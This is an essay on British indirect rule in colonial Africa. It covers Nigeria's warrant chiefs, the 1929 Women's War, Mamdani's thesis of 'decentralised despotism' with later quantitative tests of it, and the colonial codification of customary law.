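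British critics objected for other reasons. Some of Lugard's own officers had doubted from the start that the Fulani would reform. Advisers to the Labour Party argued that the empire exploited its subjects for the profit of capitalists, and wanted international committees to take responsibility for the colonies. Lugard answered with trade figures and quotations from Labour writers praising British policy in West Africa. But the advisers were attacking empire as a whole, and his figures did not show whether an emir treated his people fairly.

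Perham was more willing to criticise the system, although she admired it and relied mainly on official sources. In 1937 she urged the British to make the Native Administrations more democratic, since Nigeria could not become a democracy "while autocracy reigns in the parts". She still expected parliamentary government to be very distant. It came within a generation, and in 1961, a year after Nigeria's independence, she wrote a new introduction to her book. There she accepted that British officials had been short-sighted about the educated Africans who led the nationalist movement. In reply to the critics she asked three questions:

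- Could anything except foreign occupation have brought such large areas under one government so quickly and with relatively little violence?
- Did keeping African rulers in local government not soften the shock of conquest and preserve people's self-respect?
- Could Nigeria have become a state under its own parliamentary government in much less than sixty years?

Only the second is really about indirect rule. It is a fair point about the emirs, who kept their courts and their dignity, but less so about farmers, who had little power to remove a bad emir. The third is harder to accept. Perham also wrote that Lugard and his immediate successors had not felt called upon to think much about Nigeria's political future, so they can hardly have needed sixty years to finish building it.

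### The model spreads to Tanganyika and elsewhere

Officials carried the Nigerian system to other colonies when they changed posts. Heussler records that Percy Girouard, who succeeded Lugard in northern Nigeria, became governor of the East Africa Protectorate (later Kenya) in 1909. William Gowers, a former Resident of Kano, became governor of Uganda in 1925. Britain was already ruling through chiefs in both places, most notably in the kingdom of Buganda, so these men brought experience of a more formal version with its own treasuries and courts.

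Donald Cameron had the most influence. He was a senior official in Nigeria until 1924, and from 1925 to 1931 he governed Tanganyika, which Britain had taken from Germany in the First World War. The Germans had often used appointed agents called *akidas*, many of whom came from outside the places they governed. Cameron replaced them with Native Authorities that had their own courts and treasuries, and passed an ordinance for the new system in 1926. Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland formally adopted similar systems over the next few years, and Sierra Leone sent an officer to study Nigeria's.

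Cameron returned to govern Nigeria in 1931 and tightened British control. Under his ordinances of 1933, which Perham reprinted, a chief was anyone the Governor recognised as one, and a Native Authority could be a chief, a council or a group. The Governor could also allow appeals from native courts to British magistrates and the High Court, so litigants no longer had to depend on a Resident's review.

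Lugard warned that a system that worked well in one place might be as foreign to another as direct British rule. His own system began in northern Nigeria with emirs who already had courts, tax collectors and a written law. Much of Tanganyika had nothing comparable, and in southeastern Nigeria the British resorted to appointing warrant chiefs.

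## What happened where there were no chiefs to rule through?

Southeastern Nigeria had few rulers like the northern emirs. Most of its people were Igbo or Ibibio. The 1931 census counted about 3.2 million Igbo and about 750,000 Ibibio, but Perham thought it had missed a great many of both. They lived close together in the palm forest, in thousands of small communities that governed themselves.

### Government by elders, titles and age grades

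Perham describes one such community, the Igbo town of Nsukka, drawing on a 1931 report by the government anthropologist C. K. Meek. The head of one extended family of 111 people settled its disputes with the help of the other elders and could ban an offender from the rites at the family's ancestral shrine. A banned man lost the family's protection and the use of its land.

Six families of this kind formed a kindred of perhaps 600 or 700 people under its oldest man. Kindreds formed quarters, and four quarters made up the town. The town council met very rarely, for matters such as a smallpox epidemic or a quarrel with another town. In Igbo towns generally, the elder who presided at such a meeting seldom had direct authority over any kindred except his own.

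Other groups drew their members from different families. People of similar age belonged to an age grade, which had public duties and could fine members who shirked them. Men could also rise through title societies by paying fees and giving feasts. A high title gave even a young man a voice in council, and a share of the fees that later entrants paid. In Nsukka, titled women supervised other women's conduct, settled their disputes and helped to regulate the markets. Bolt, Gardner and colleagues (2022) add in *African Political Institutions and the Impact of Colonialism* that Igbo villages tended to have two rival halves that kept each other in check. The Ibibio had similar arrangements, although their clans were easier to trace and their secret societies more important.

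Perham suspected that people idealised this system when they described it to officials. It had harsh features, such as selling thieves into slavery. Nobody in it had the right to command a whole district, as the British wanted a chief to do.

The Aro, a trading people near the Cross River, came closest to a regional authority. They controlled an oracle that judged serious disputes from a very large area, and probably sold many of the losers as slaves. The British sent a military expedition against them in 1901. Some officers later regretted that the government had not tried to rule through the Aro, since no one else had influence across so many communities. Elsewhere the British had to subdue the country almost town by town, and they were still sending several expeditions a year in 1904.

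### Warrant chiefs and native courts

The British needed people to judge disputes and pass on orders, so they appointed chiefs. A. E. Afigbo's history *The Warrant Chiefs* (1972) dates the system from 1891 to 1929. An officer chose a man, and the government gave him a warrant, the certificate that made him a judge in a native court. Some already had authority in their small communities. Others had attracted an officer's attention, or were rich enough to bribe a public meeting into choosing them. Meek found that many of Nsukka's leading men had no warrant.

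The warrant entitled its holder to sit in court with a few other chiefs, who took turns on the bench. Because there was no other local authority, District Officers also used the courts to carry out their orders. At first the government mainly demanded labour to build roads and carry loads. A single court might cover 100,000 people, some of whom had to walk 20 or 30 miles to reach it. A warrant chief could therefore end up judging family quarrels among people who had never recognised him as a leader.

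Officials sometimes obtained labour under a law made for coastal trading groups called Houses. Each House consisted of a head, his free followers and his slaves. The law, a 1901 ordinance, allowed courts to punish members who disobeyed the head. The government extended it inland, where there were no Houses, and officials there used its penalties to make local headmen supply porters and other workers. Lugard repealed the ordinance in 1915 because he thought it protected slavery.

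Lugard also removed the British officers who had presided over the native courts. He hoped this would make the courts more African, but much of the power passed to the court clerk. The clerk understood the writs and printed forms, and he was always there, while the chiefs came only for court sessions. District Officers sent him their instructions, and some chiefs addressed him as "Master". A 1922 government report called the court messengers under him "licensed libertines". When Perham entered an Igbo compound with a British officer, two children ran crying to their grandfather, who reassured them that the visitors were not court messengers.

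A clerk who wrote the summonses and kept the records in English was well placed to demand money from people who could not read them. The National Archives' *Ogu Umunwanyi, Ekong Iban, Women's War* (2023) describes warrant chiefs who imposed unfair regulations and imprisoned their critics. *Colonial Political Re-Engineering and the Genesis of Modern Corruption* (Njoku, 2005) uses the warrant chiefs as a case study of how corruption in African public service began. Bribery leaves few records, so it is hard to establish how much the chiefs and clerks took.

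Villagers could do little about a bad chief, who held his warrant for life unless the government withdrew it. A family could punish one of its own elders by refusing to cooperate with him, but a warrant chief could call on the government for support. Villagers could complain to the District Officer, but only through an interpreter, because no British administrator had mastered Igbo even by the mid-1930s. The chief therefore had upward accountability but almost no downward accountability.

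### Taxing the men and counting the women

The 1922 report persuaded the governor, Hugh Clifford, to promise a return to older institutions, although his officers knew little about them. The government decided the new local bodies would need native treasuries, which meant introducing a direct tax. In 1927 people in Warri Province responded by boycotting trade, palm production and the native courts for several months. Police patrols ended the boycott, and four people died. The government began collecting the tax from men throughout the southeast in 1928. Half of it went to the native treasuries, which the District Officers ran themselves.

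Lyons records in *The Women's War Breaks Out* that about 3,000 women demonstrated against new market tolls in April 1925. A second women's movement that November called for a return to traditional values.

In September 1929 Captain J. Cook, temporarily in charge of the Bende division, found his tax lists confusing and ordered a new count that included women, children and livestock. Women concluded that they would be taxed next. They had good reason to distrust officials, because in 1926 the government had counted the area's men without telling them it meant to tax them. The price of palm produce was also falling, while new customs duties had raised the price of everyday imports.

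The conflict began on 23 November at Oloko, where the warrant chief, Okugo, had reluctantly sent Mark Emeruwa to do the counting. Emeruwa told Nwanyeruwa, a woman who was pressing palm oil, to count her goats and sheep. She replied, "Was your mother counted?" and they scuffled. According to Perham, they seized each other by the throat, but Nwanyeruwa testified that Emeruwa had seized her.

Women sent palm leaves around the neighbourhood as a call for help. Crowds came to Oloko and "sat on" the men responsible, a customary punishment in which women danced and sang around a man's house. They also demanded Okugo's cap, the badge of his office. The British officer at Bende arrested Okugo and threw the cap to a crowd he estimated at more than 10,000. On 4 December Okugo was sentenced to two years in prison. Perham gives the charge as assault, but the National Archives gives it as spreading news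 likely to cause alarm.

Officials repeatedly promised not to tax women, but the women did not believe them, and the protests spread across Owerri and Calabar provinces. At Aba, a railway town, about 10,000 women looted European stores and Barclays Bank and freed the prisoners from the jail. The Oloko women telegraphed the District Officer at Aba, asking him to tell the looters to stop. They said their own tax dispute was settled and that there had been "nothing like houses destroying" at Oloko when it began.

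In most places the women were more interested in the courts and chiefs than in looting. Perham, who drew on the two commissions of inquiry, counted attacks on native courts in 16 centres and wrote that the women broke up or burned most of the buildings. *The Aba Women's Rebellion*, by Davies, lists ten courts as destroyed, which is consistent with Perham's count if the others were only damaged. The women did not seriously injure anyone. At Ahoada they burned the court but posted a guard to protect the District Officer, saying that he was a stranger and should not suffer.

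### The shootings

Officers in Calabar Province had begun a similar count, and one of them counted houses and the pegs where women tied their goats. At Utu Etim Ekpo, women burned the native court and looted a European store. On 15 December, troops there fired on them with rifles and a Lewis light machine gun.

The next day at Opobo, the District Officer met a crowd from behind a bamboo fence. The women made him write down that the government would not tax them, that they did not want men to pay tax either, and that the local chief should go. They then asked for six typed copies. As the crowd grew to about 1,500, some of the women struck at him with sticks and the fence began to give way. An army lieutenant shot one of the leaders with his revolver, and his men fired two volleys. Many women had believed that soldiers would not shoot them. One explained that they called themselves vultures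 because nobody kills a vulture, even when it takes food in the market.

| Incident, December 1929 | Dead | Wounded |
|---|---|---|
| Women hit by a British doctor's car during a protest, 11 December | 2 women | None listed |
| Utu Etim Ekpo, 15 December | 18 women | 19 |
| Opobo, 16 December | 31 women, 1 man | 31 women |

The deaths in these incidents total 52. BlackPast's *Aba Women's Riots (November-December 1929)* puts the number of women killed at more than 50, and Davies at about 55. Perham dates the Opobo shooting to 17 December, but the official casualty list and a government statement in Hansard's *Southern Nigeria (Disturbances)* give the 16th.

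In January 1930, a commission of two officials cleared everyone responsible for the firing. Many people considered this inadequate, so the government appointed a second commission of six, two of them African barristers, which heard 485 witnesses. A question in Parliament cited the second commission's finding that the firing at Utu Etim Ekpo was unjustified (Hansard, 1930). Nigeria's Legislative Council nevertheless voted 35 to 2 against punishing the officers the commission had censured. The Colonial Secretary, Sidney Webb, declined to say that any of the shooting had been unnecessary, but he called the tax "injudicious and premature".

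The second commission named fear of a tax on women as the main cause of the Women's War, as the women themselves called it, and discontent with the native courts as an important contributing cause. But the false rumour of a tax cannot explain everything, because women went on attacking courts after officials had denied it. A witness quoted in *Peasants, Depression, and Rural Revolts* wanted the men's tax abolished too, and others told court members at Owerrinta that all white men should go home. The testimony passed through interpreters, so its exact wording is uncertain, but the choice of targets supports the historian A. Adu Boahen, who rejected the official name "Aba riots" and called the events a rebellion.

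### Councils and mass benches

The government now tried to find out how people had governed themselves before the conquest. By the end of 1934, officers advised by Meek had submitted 199 reports on local institutions, although most of the officers did not speak the local languages. They were instructed to ignore existing administrative boundaries and to let the people make the final decision on any new arrangement.

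Courts and councils serving smaller areas replaced the old ones. Warri Province went from 52 native courts to 250 in a few years. The elders or family heads of a whole group of villages could now sit as judges in place of a few warrant chiefs, on what Perham called a "massed bench". Some benches had a hundred members or more. One clan in Calabar Province objected that a court should not be a market and had its villages take turns on the bench. In another division, the elders were horrified that each one's share of a month's fees was sixpence.

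The new system also reduced the clerk's power. Most village courts had no regular clerk, and clan courts told theirs to close the record book during the trial and write only a short summary at the end. Perham thought bribery had survived but was harder with so many judges, one of whom was probably related to the litigant.

The encyclopedia article *Warrant Chiefs, Africa* says that the British abolished the warrant chiefs after the Women's War. The change was gradual. Officers had reorganised nearly all of Warri by the end of 1933, but they were still working on Owerri in 1934. In some places people asked to keep their old courts or complained that the new ones were just as corrupt.

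### Who held power afterwards

The protest changed who held local power. Family heads and elders took over the work of a few appointed men, and villages could usually choose their own representatives. Bolt and colleagues argue that British officials found it cheaper to enlarge existing councils because inventing autocratic chiefs provoked revolts. This argument fits the southeast after 1929, but the British had relied on invented chiefs there for decades before that.

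The government still decided which councils and courts had legal standing. It also limited their powers: a typical village court could hear claims for debt up to £10 and imprison people for no more than a month. Men still had to pay the tax, and half of it went to the central government. Few councils kept their own cash, although they now discussed how to spend it. They also collected the tax, often much faster than the warrant chiefs had, so the reform improved tax collection for the government as well as giving villagers better judges.

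Women gained less than men. The National Archives reports that some replaced warrant chiefs and served on native courts, but the official membership lists Perham quotes consist mainly of elders, family heads and title holders. Some British officers also wanted to encourage women's organisations, but Perham thought the government knew too little about them to do so. According to The Gale Review's *'Sporadic riots' and 'false reports'*, the second commission urged more attention to women's political influence but also wanted to ban mass meetings, which women had used to bring down Okugo.

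## Did indirect rule turn chiefs into local despots?

A warrant chief had a court and the government's backing, and the people he judged could not dismiss him. In *Citizen and Subject* (1996), Mahmood Mamdani argued that colonial rule produced this "decentralised despotism" across Africa, even where the chiefs came from old ruling families.

### Mamdani's argument

Mamdani was writing in the 1990s, when mainly urban movements were demanding elections, a free press and constitutional rights. The historian Bill Freund explains in *Democracy and the Colonial Heritage in Africa*, a review essay from about 1999, that Mamdani doubted such reforms would do much for the rural poor, whose problems had more local causes. Mamdani's argument has five steps.

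1. Colonial governments divided the population into citizens and subjects. Citizens lived mainly in the towns under civil law, and at first nearly all of them were European. Rural Africans were subjects under customary law, the rules that colonial courts and officials recognised as their people's own. Africans in the towns were outside a chief's authority, but racial laws denied them the rights of citizens.
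2. In the countryside, one chief made the rules, judged people who broke them and enforced the penalties. A farmer who refused to work on a road could face the same man as lawmaker, accuser and judge.
3. Colonial support removed the older checks on chiefs. Before the conquest, a bad chief risked defiance from his council, a challenge from a rival or the loss of followers who moved away. Afterwards the government protected him.
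4. Chiefs and officials decided what custom required, so they could present forced labour and other new demands as customary duties.
5. Independence removed the racial barriers to citizenship, but many new governments left the chiefs' powers in place. More radical ones ruled the peasants from the capital instead, which Mamdani considered another kind of despotism.

He put some of this in absolute terms, and those claims are the easiest part of the book to test. In passages that Bolt and colleagues quote, he wrote that the chief's power was "total and absolute, unchecked and unrestrained", and that the British assumed "a king at the center of every polity".

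*African Chiefs*, an article in the economics journal *Public Choice*, supports the third step with an argument about incentives. In late precolonial West Africa, chiefs competed for followers and kept any revenue left after paying for government, so they lost income when people left. British rule reduced this competition and shielded chiefs from the consequences of governing badly, and by the end of the colonial period corruption and extortion were widespread. The argument makes sense, but even before the conquest people could not always realistically leave a chief, since a family on the move risked capture by slave raiders. Bolt and colleagues also note that imported guns had already strengthened rulers in northern Nigeria and around the Great Lakes in the nineteenth century.

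### Apartheid as the general form of colonial rule

Apartheid was the system of racial separation that South Africa's National Party built after 1948. Mamdani saw it as, in his publisher's words, "the generic form of the colonial state in Africa", though many writers treated it as an exception in African history. He saw both halves of the colonial state in South Africa, where the government ruled Africans in the rural reserves through chiefs and customary law, and ruled Africans in the cities directly, without political rights.

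In this account, the British set the pattern of indirect rule, the French moved towards it after trying direct rule, and South Africa adopted it late, when many Africans had already left the reserves to work in towns and mines. Mamdani argues that apartheid was so harsh because the government "first had to push natives back into the confines of native institutions" (quoted in Gencoglu's 2019 review of *Citizen and Subject*). Jan Smuts, who served twice as prime minister, had defended the idea before apartheid, under the name "institutional segregation", in a lecture at Oxford in 1929.

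Freund finds the comparison valuable, but thinks it works better for the years before 1948, when South Africa's Native Affairs Department was inconsistent and short of money, much like colonial governments further north. He argues that the most important changes under apartheid took place in the cities. The government built huge townships there because industry needed a stable black workforce, and it ran them through officials, not chiefs. South Africa also had a parliament elected by whites and a far more developed capitalist economy than most colonies. Perham, who admired British rule through the emirs, intensely disliked South Africa when she visited.

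The protests against apartheid partly support both men's arguments. In 1976 the government turned migrant workers against the school pupils leading an uprising in the townships, which is the kind of division between rural and urban Africans that Mamdani's theory predicts. By the mid-1980s the tactic no longer worked, and resistance was spreading to remote parts of the country. Mamdani's comparison therefore explains much about how South Africa governed its reserves, but less about the cities, where apartheid met its main opposition.

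### The historians' objections

The anthropologist Jean Copans (1998), in a review of Mamdani's book, complained that it had only one idea, the gap between town and country. He thought Mamdani had chosen his examples more or less at random, mostly from British colonies, and had described precolonial societies far too schematically. The last criticism is serious because nobody can tell how much power chiefs gained under colonial rule without knowing how much they had before.

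Copans and Freund both thought Mamdani drew the line between town and country too sharply. Millions of Africans crossed it to work, trade or visit relatives. Many West African towns were older than colonial rule, and their merchants had long dealt with both Europeans and rulers inland. Freund's example is Léopold Senghor, later Senegal's first president. He came out of the politics of four coastal towns whose inhabitants had French citizenship, but his power grew greatly once he allied himself with the Muslim brotherhoods.

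Critics also complained that Mamdani gave Africans too little part in shaping the system. He dealt with colonial power in the first half of his book and resistance in the second, whereas historians such as John Lonsdale and Terence Ranger had been studying how each affected the other. Freund argues that rural people partly created the chiefs' authority, and that rebels often wanted a more legitimate chief rather than no chief. The Rwenzururu movement in western Uganda, for example, set up its own kingdom. Freund also cites Afigbo's evidence that the warrant chiefs gained a remarkable amount of legitimacy fairly quickly. Some of them may have, but that is hard to reconcile with the Women's War of 1929.

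In *Colonialism in Question* (2005), Frederick Cooper, a historian of colonial Africa, criticized Mamdani's book as an example of "leapfrogging legacies", in which a writer connects an old policy to a present problem and skips the years between. Mamdani linked the chiefs of the 1920s and 1930s to the politics of the 1980s and 1990s. Cooper thought this neglected the 1950s and 1960s, when Africans claimed the rights of citizens and joined unions and parties that reached across ethnic lines. Freund likewise thought too much had happened since independence for chiefs and custom to explain most rural poverty and misrule.

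Mamdani answered some of his critics in a preface to the 2018 edition. According to Gencoglu, he said it was a mistake to read the book "as competing with the historians", because he was using their work to understand the present. He also defended his focus on indirect rule, arguing that colonial governments had used custom as an instrument of power and that governments still divided people by turning cultural differences into political ones.

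The first reply is a fair answer to critics who wanted a fuller history of the continent, but not to those who thought he had the history wrong, because the book traces present-day politics to what colonial governments did to chiefs. If most chiefs in the 1950s had to share power with councils, new governments did not inherit the despots he described.

### Counting chiefs and councils

Until recently, scholars mostly used selected examples to argue about whether indirect rule turned chiefs into despots. Bolt and colleagues instead collected information on 463 native treasuries in eleven British territories around 1950. They studied treasuries because a ruler who alone controls the money is well placed to become a despot. Their main source was Lord Hailey's surveys from the late 1940s, both the five published volumes and the local officials' reports on which those volumes were based.

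They sorted each Native Authority into one of three types according to whom the colony's official gazette legally recognised: a chief alone, a chief together with a council, or a council alone. The Emir of Kano counts as a chief alone because his council could only advise him. Overall, 17 per cent of Native Authorities were a chief alone, 35 per cent a chief and council, and 48 per cent a council alone. The table gives the eight largest groups of treasuries.

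| Area | Treasuries | Chief alone | Chief and council | Council alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Nigeria | 95 | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| Gold Coast | 87 | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| Northern Nigeria | 59 | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| Tanganyika | 52 | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| Northern Rhodesia | 42 | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Western Nigeria | 39 | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Kenya | 26 | 12% | 0% | 88% |
| Nyasaland | 16 | 54% | 0% | 45% |

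Bolt and colleagues then used ethnographic surveys and histories to classify how each area was governed before colonial rule. About 80 per cent of the treasuries covered areas that had no state, 13 per cent covered areas with a state whose ruler regularly had to heed a council, and 7 per cent covered areas with a state whose ruler did not. Government in the colonial period closely matched these earlier arrangements. Chiefs ruled alone in 89 per cent of the areas that had had an unconstrained ruler, but in only 15 per cent of those with a constrained ruler and 11 per cent of those without a state. The difference remained large after they allowed for population, cash crops, European landholding, railways and several other influences.

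Of the 63 precolonial states in the study, 32 had unconstrained rulers. Twenty-six of the 63 were emirates of the Sokoto Caliphate. Most of these emirates were authoritarian, while almost all rulers outside the caliphate were constrained. So most of the emirs who ruled alone around 1950 had autocratic predecessors.

### Who sat on the councils

A chief could easily control a council if he chose its members, but chiefs' appointees were the largest group on only 12 per cent of the councils. Northern Rhodesia was an exception, at 48 per cent. Traditional elites, typically men whose inherited title carried a seat, were the largest group on 56 per cent of the councils. Members chosen by popular selection, either directly or through lower councils, were the largest group on 30 per cent, and British officials' appointees on 3 per cent.

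Some councils had real power. In Asante, in the Gold Coast, elders had been able to dethrone a chief who ignored them, and the practice continued in many places under the British. According to a report on nearby Kwahu, the paramount chief had one vote on his council and could lead it only where its members were likely to follow. Councils took part in setting the budget at 31 of the 33 Gold Coast treasuries with information on how this was done.

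Spending gives a more general test. Treasuries run mainly by lone chiefs spent about 39 per cent of their money on administration, mostly salaries, compared with 18 per cent where the Native Authority included a council. Bolt and colleagues take this as a sign that councils stopped chiefs from rewarding themselves. That may be partly right, but an emirate also had to pay district heads, judges and police, so its wage bill would have been large even under an emir who paid himself modestly. The gap was still about 12 percentage points between treasuries in the same colony. But authorities with councils did not clearly spend more on schools, medical care and roads, which took about a third of the budget under both kinds of authority.

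### From preserved councils to restored ones

In 2022 Bolt and colleagues attributed these results mainly to continuity. The British were short of money, so they largely left existing institutions alone or combined small ones into councils large enough to support a treasury. Bolt and colleagues treated the warrant chiefs as an exception.

Bolt, Gardner and colleagues have since changed this explanation. *Councils and Indirect Rule in British Africa* (2025) still finds that colonial councils reflected precolonial ones, but "not through simple continuity mechanisms". Africans pressed British officials to introduce or reintroduce councils, both in areas that had never had a central ruler and in areas where one had been constrained. In a revised abstract, Bolt and colleagues attribute the councils to reforms that replaced "ineffective installed agents". Another abstract, which OxTalks published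 for a seminar, adds that these early agents often could not keep the peace or raise revenue because they lacked traditional authority. By November 2025, Bolt and colleagues were saying that local resistance led officials to "reinstate" councils.

Both explanations fit the pattern of 1950, but they differ on the decades before it. If officials had to bring councils back, they must first have removed or ignored them in many places, which would bring the early colonial period closer to Mamdani's description. The newer explanation also answers the complaint that he left out African initiative, because it treats pressure from ordinary people as a cause of the change. Bolt and Gardner (2020), in *How Africans Shaped British Colonial Institutions*, had reached a similar conclusion from tax records of Native Authorities in four colonies, finding that local governments' capacity depended partly on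 relations between African elites and the colonial government.

### What the figures leave open

These figures depend heavily on when the surveys were done. Of the 463 treasuries, 95 were in eastern Nigeria, and nearly all of those had councils alone, but only because the British had replaced the warrant chiefs during the 1930s. A survey in 1925 would have produced very different results. Without eastern Nigeria, the share of treasuries with councils alone in 1950 falls from 48 to about 35 per cent, and the share with lone chiefs rises from 17 to about 21 per cent.

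Western Nigeria changed even later. In 1939 British law still recognised the *oba*, or king, as the only Native Authority in each of the region's five main Yoruba states. Officials added the councils in the late 1940s, and many of their new members were popularly chosen. Buganda's council gained 36 popularly selected members after 1945. Hailey thus surveyed British Africa when its local governments were probably at their least autocratic.

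The Yoruba case also shows that a legal title can make a chief sound more autocratic than he was. An official wrote in 1950 that "Sole Native Authority" had sounded autocratic but that the kings had normally consulted their councils before doing anything that affected the community. The Emir of Kano, too, usually sought his councillors' opinion before any major decision. If custom could restrain chiefs without legal recognition, then recognising a council in law presumably did not guarantee that it would restrain them. Hailey had warned that busy officers would be tempted to deal with the chief alone.

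Some of the councils were less of a check on chiefs than the name suggests. In Bukoba, in Tanganyika, eight chiefs each governed their own area and shared control of a treasury through the Council of Bukoba Chiefs. Bolt and colleagues classify this as a council alone because no single chief ran the treasury. They also tried classifying such cases as a chief and council, but we can't learn much about a farmer's position from either label. The other seven chiefs might stop a farmer's chief from taking too much from the shared treasury, but still let that chief demand the farmer's labour or judge him unfairly.

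The study's main weakness as a test of Mamdani is that it measures only whether other members of the local elite shared control of the treasury, while his argument was also about courts, forced labour and whether peasants could remove their rulers. A council of hereditary title holders could restrain a chief without being accountable to the people it ruled. Councils with many elected members were more accountable. The Egba council in western Nigeria, for example, had 73 elected members in 1949 and only 13 who sat by title. But popularly selected members were the largest group on fewer than a third of councils.

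The count of treasuries also gives a small local government the same weight as a large one. Northern Nigeria had more than twice as many people as eastern Nigeria but far fewer treasuries, so the share of Africans who lived under a lone chief must have been higher than 17 per cent. The study covers only British territories, and it deals with South Africa, Southern Rhodesia and Sierra Leone separately because Hailey's material on them was missing or too thin.

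### What is left of the thesis

The evidence is strong enough to reject Mamdani's claim that British rule put an unchecked chief over every rural African. Around 1950, most Native Authorities included a council, nearly half had no single ruler, and they varied along older political lines. The clearest remaining despots, the emirs of northern Nigeria, came from dynasties that predated colonial rule. Colonial rule kept those dynasties in office, protected them from revolt and took away their armies.

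The claim is stronger for the early decades, at least in places where the British installed men without traditional authority. Testing it in the French and Belgian colonies requires a different kind of evidence. Counting councils cannot disprove the division between citizens and subjects, because a villager with an active local council could still live under a different law from a European in the capital and have no say in the colony's government. Bolt and colleagues agree that colonial rule was authoritarian at the national level and that it hardened ethnic identities.

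Mamdani's recent defenders value that division most. In *The Making of the Essential Mamdani*, Ibrahim Abdullah (2026) argues that the book's decisive point was that colonial governments created two separate sets of institutions and so helped to make people into citizens or subjects. They gave "tribe" and "custom" political force by governing through them. Abdullah traces this idea to debates at the University of Dar es Salaam from the late 1960s to the early 1980s, where African scholars such as Archie Mafeje were already attacking the notion that tribes were timeless. Some of Mamdani's old colleagues there felt betrayed when he stopped writing in terms of class and imperialism. In the 2018 preface, he replied that he had given up their language but not the question of how power and inequality worked.

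Abdullah's essay explains where the thesis came from and why it lasted, but does not weigh the evidence on councils. His reading makes the thesis easier to defend because it depends less on how powerful each chief was. But the thesis also becomes harder to test, since researchers would have to show that living under customary law changed how people saw themselves and what they could claim from the state.

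The fifth step, on what followed independence, is still disputed. Mamdani traced much of the later authoritarianism to the countryside, where chiefs kept their powers. Bolt and colleagues suggest that it came from the central government. Colonial governments had joined peoples with very different ways of restraining their rulers into single states, and none of those methods restrained a president who controlled the army and the national budget. They offer this as a conjecture, and it cannot be confirmed from their figures because those stop around 1950.

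## What did colonial rule do to customary law, women and land?

Mamdani accused chiefs and officials of presenting new demands as old custom. They could do this because most African custom was unwritten, so colonial courts had to rely on others to say what it was.

Before colonial rule, elders often settled a dispute by bargaining with the families until both sides could accept the result. People knew the general principles, but how strictly the elders applied them depended on who was involved. Colonial courts wanted rules that they could apply to anyone, and they usually got them like this:

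1. An official asked chiefs and elders, nearly all of them older men, what the custom was.
2. He wrote down their answer as a general rule, often without the exceptions.
3. A court relied on the rule to decide a case.
4. Later courts followed that decision, and lawyers repeated it in textbooks.

In 1898 the chief justice of Lagos, Thomas Rayner, reported that land there belonged to the community, the village or the family, and that "the notion of individual ownership is quite foreign to native ideas". In 1921 the Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal, relied on his report to decide a Lagos land case, and lawyers elsewhere in British Africa later cited the judgment.

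In South Africa, according to *Customary succession and the development of customary law*, a "loose principle" that favoured male heirs similarly became a rule that the oldest male inherited. But the historian Brett Shadle found that officials in Kenya refused to codify customary law because they wanted African courts to be able to adapt it.

### Customs that British courts refused to enforce

British courts enforced African custom only if it passed a "repugnancy" test. In Natal, a colony in what is now South Africa, an 1849 ordinance kept African law except where it was repugnant to "the general principles of humanity recognised throughout the civilised world". Many later colonies tested custom against "natural justice, equity and good conscience". A judge first decided what the custom was and then whether it was too offensive to enforce.

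Colonial judges could reject claims based on custom. In a Nigerian case of 1932, a man had paid bridewealth, the payment a husband makes to his wife's family, for a girl who later had children with another man. He claimed the children under a custom that made them his until he got his money back, but the judge refused to enforce it. In 1938 a judge in Tanganyika would not let a creditor seize a father's cattle to pay for his son's wrongdoing, saying that the court could apply only "its own British standard".

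Customs that resembled European law were more likely to pass the test. In *Nonkululeko Letta Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha*, a 2004 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court, Deputy Chief Justice Pius Langa quoted an earlier ruling by the president of the Native Appeal Court. The president saw nothing unjust in barring women from going to court without a guardian, because the country's common law imposed "a similar disability" on many wives. The test protected some people from harsh customs, but it did little for women whose disadvantages European judges thought normal.

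### Did colonial rule invent custom?

In a 1971 essay, the anthropologist Elizabeth Colson argued that colonial officials and African leaders had together created much of what they called customary land law. Officials assumed that every piece of land must have an owner. When they could not find an individual owner, they assigned the land to a community and its chief, even if nobody had previously claimed rights over empty land.

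The historian Terence Ranger argued more broadly in *The Invention of Tradition in Colonial Africa* (1983) that Europeans, who believed African custom was ancient and unchanging, made it far more rigid by writing it down. Elders then appealed to tradition against the young, men against women, paramount chiefs against their subjects, and established residents against newcomers.

In *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), the legal historian Martin Chanock described how this happened in colonial Malawi and Zambia. Older men were losing control as young men earned wages in the mines and wives left their husbands. The older men told officials that adulterers had once been punished severely, and the officials, who were worried about disorder, had a motive to believe them. The resulting customary law partly reflected the older men's side of these family disputes.

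Sara Berry (1992), in *Hegemony on a Shoestring*, doubted that officials were strong enough to fix custom in this way. They had little money and few staff, and their inquiries often produced conflicting testimony. In her view, they started arguments about tradition that they could not end. In western Nigeria, for example, the British placed the Yoruba states under the Alafin, or king, of Oyo, although Ibadan had been stronger than Oyo since the 1850s. Ibadan's leaders kept objecting, and the government separated the two in 1934.

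Ranger himself later decided that "invention" gave Europeans too much credit and Africans too little. Thomas Spear developed this criticism in *Neo-traditionalism and the Limits of Invention in British Colonial Africa* (2003). Officials needed chiefs people would obey, and those chiefs had to look after their communities to stay legitimate. A new tradition therefore had to draw on ideas that people already recognised. Africans had also been reinterpreting their traditions long before the British arrived, so a custom was not false just because it had changed.

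Spear's argument fits southeastern Nigeria, where the British never secured general acceptance for the warrant chiefs and replaced them after the Women's War. It applies less well where magistrates could enforce a written code without a chief's help. It also matters whose acceptance officials needed, because a rule could seem traditional to fathers and elders but unfair to their daughters and wives, whom officials seldom asked.

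### Natal: women as permanent minors

Natal wrote down its version of customary law earlier than most colonies. Before 1875, Theophilus Shepstone, its Secretary for Native Affairs, heard appeals from the magistrates' courts himself. According to Mothokoa Mamashela's *The history of the creation of the Customary Law of Marriage* (2022), Shepstone claimed to be following custom by acting as *induna*, or chief officer, to the Supreme Chief, who was the colony's British governor.

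A board began preparing a code in 1875 and finished it in 1878. The colony's legislators, few of whom knew much about customary law, then spent years amending it, and a revised code appeared in 1891. Meanwhile, Britain had annexed Zululand in 1887 and made the 1878 version law there. For more than thirty years, until a single law covered both territories in 1927, neighbouring magistrates applied different official versions of custom, so it is hard to see either version as simply a record of what people did. Mamashela argues that codification took away the law's diversity and flexibility.

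The Code made African women perpetual minors under a male guardian unless the authorities exempted or emancipated them. Langa quoted the legal scholar Thandabantu Nhlapo, who explained how this distorted earlier practice. Before colonial rule, everyone under a household head had been a minor, including unmarried sons and married sons who had not yet set up their own homes. Sons could leave that position by founding a household, but under the Code most women remained minors for life.

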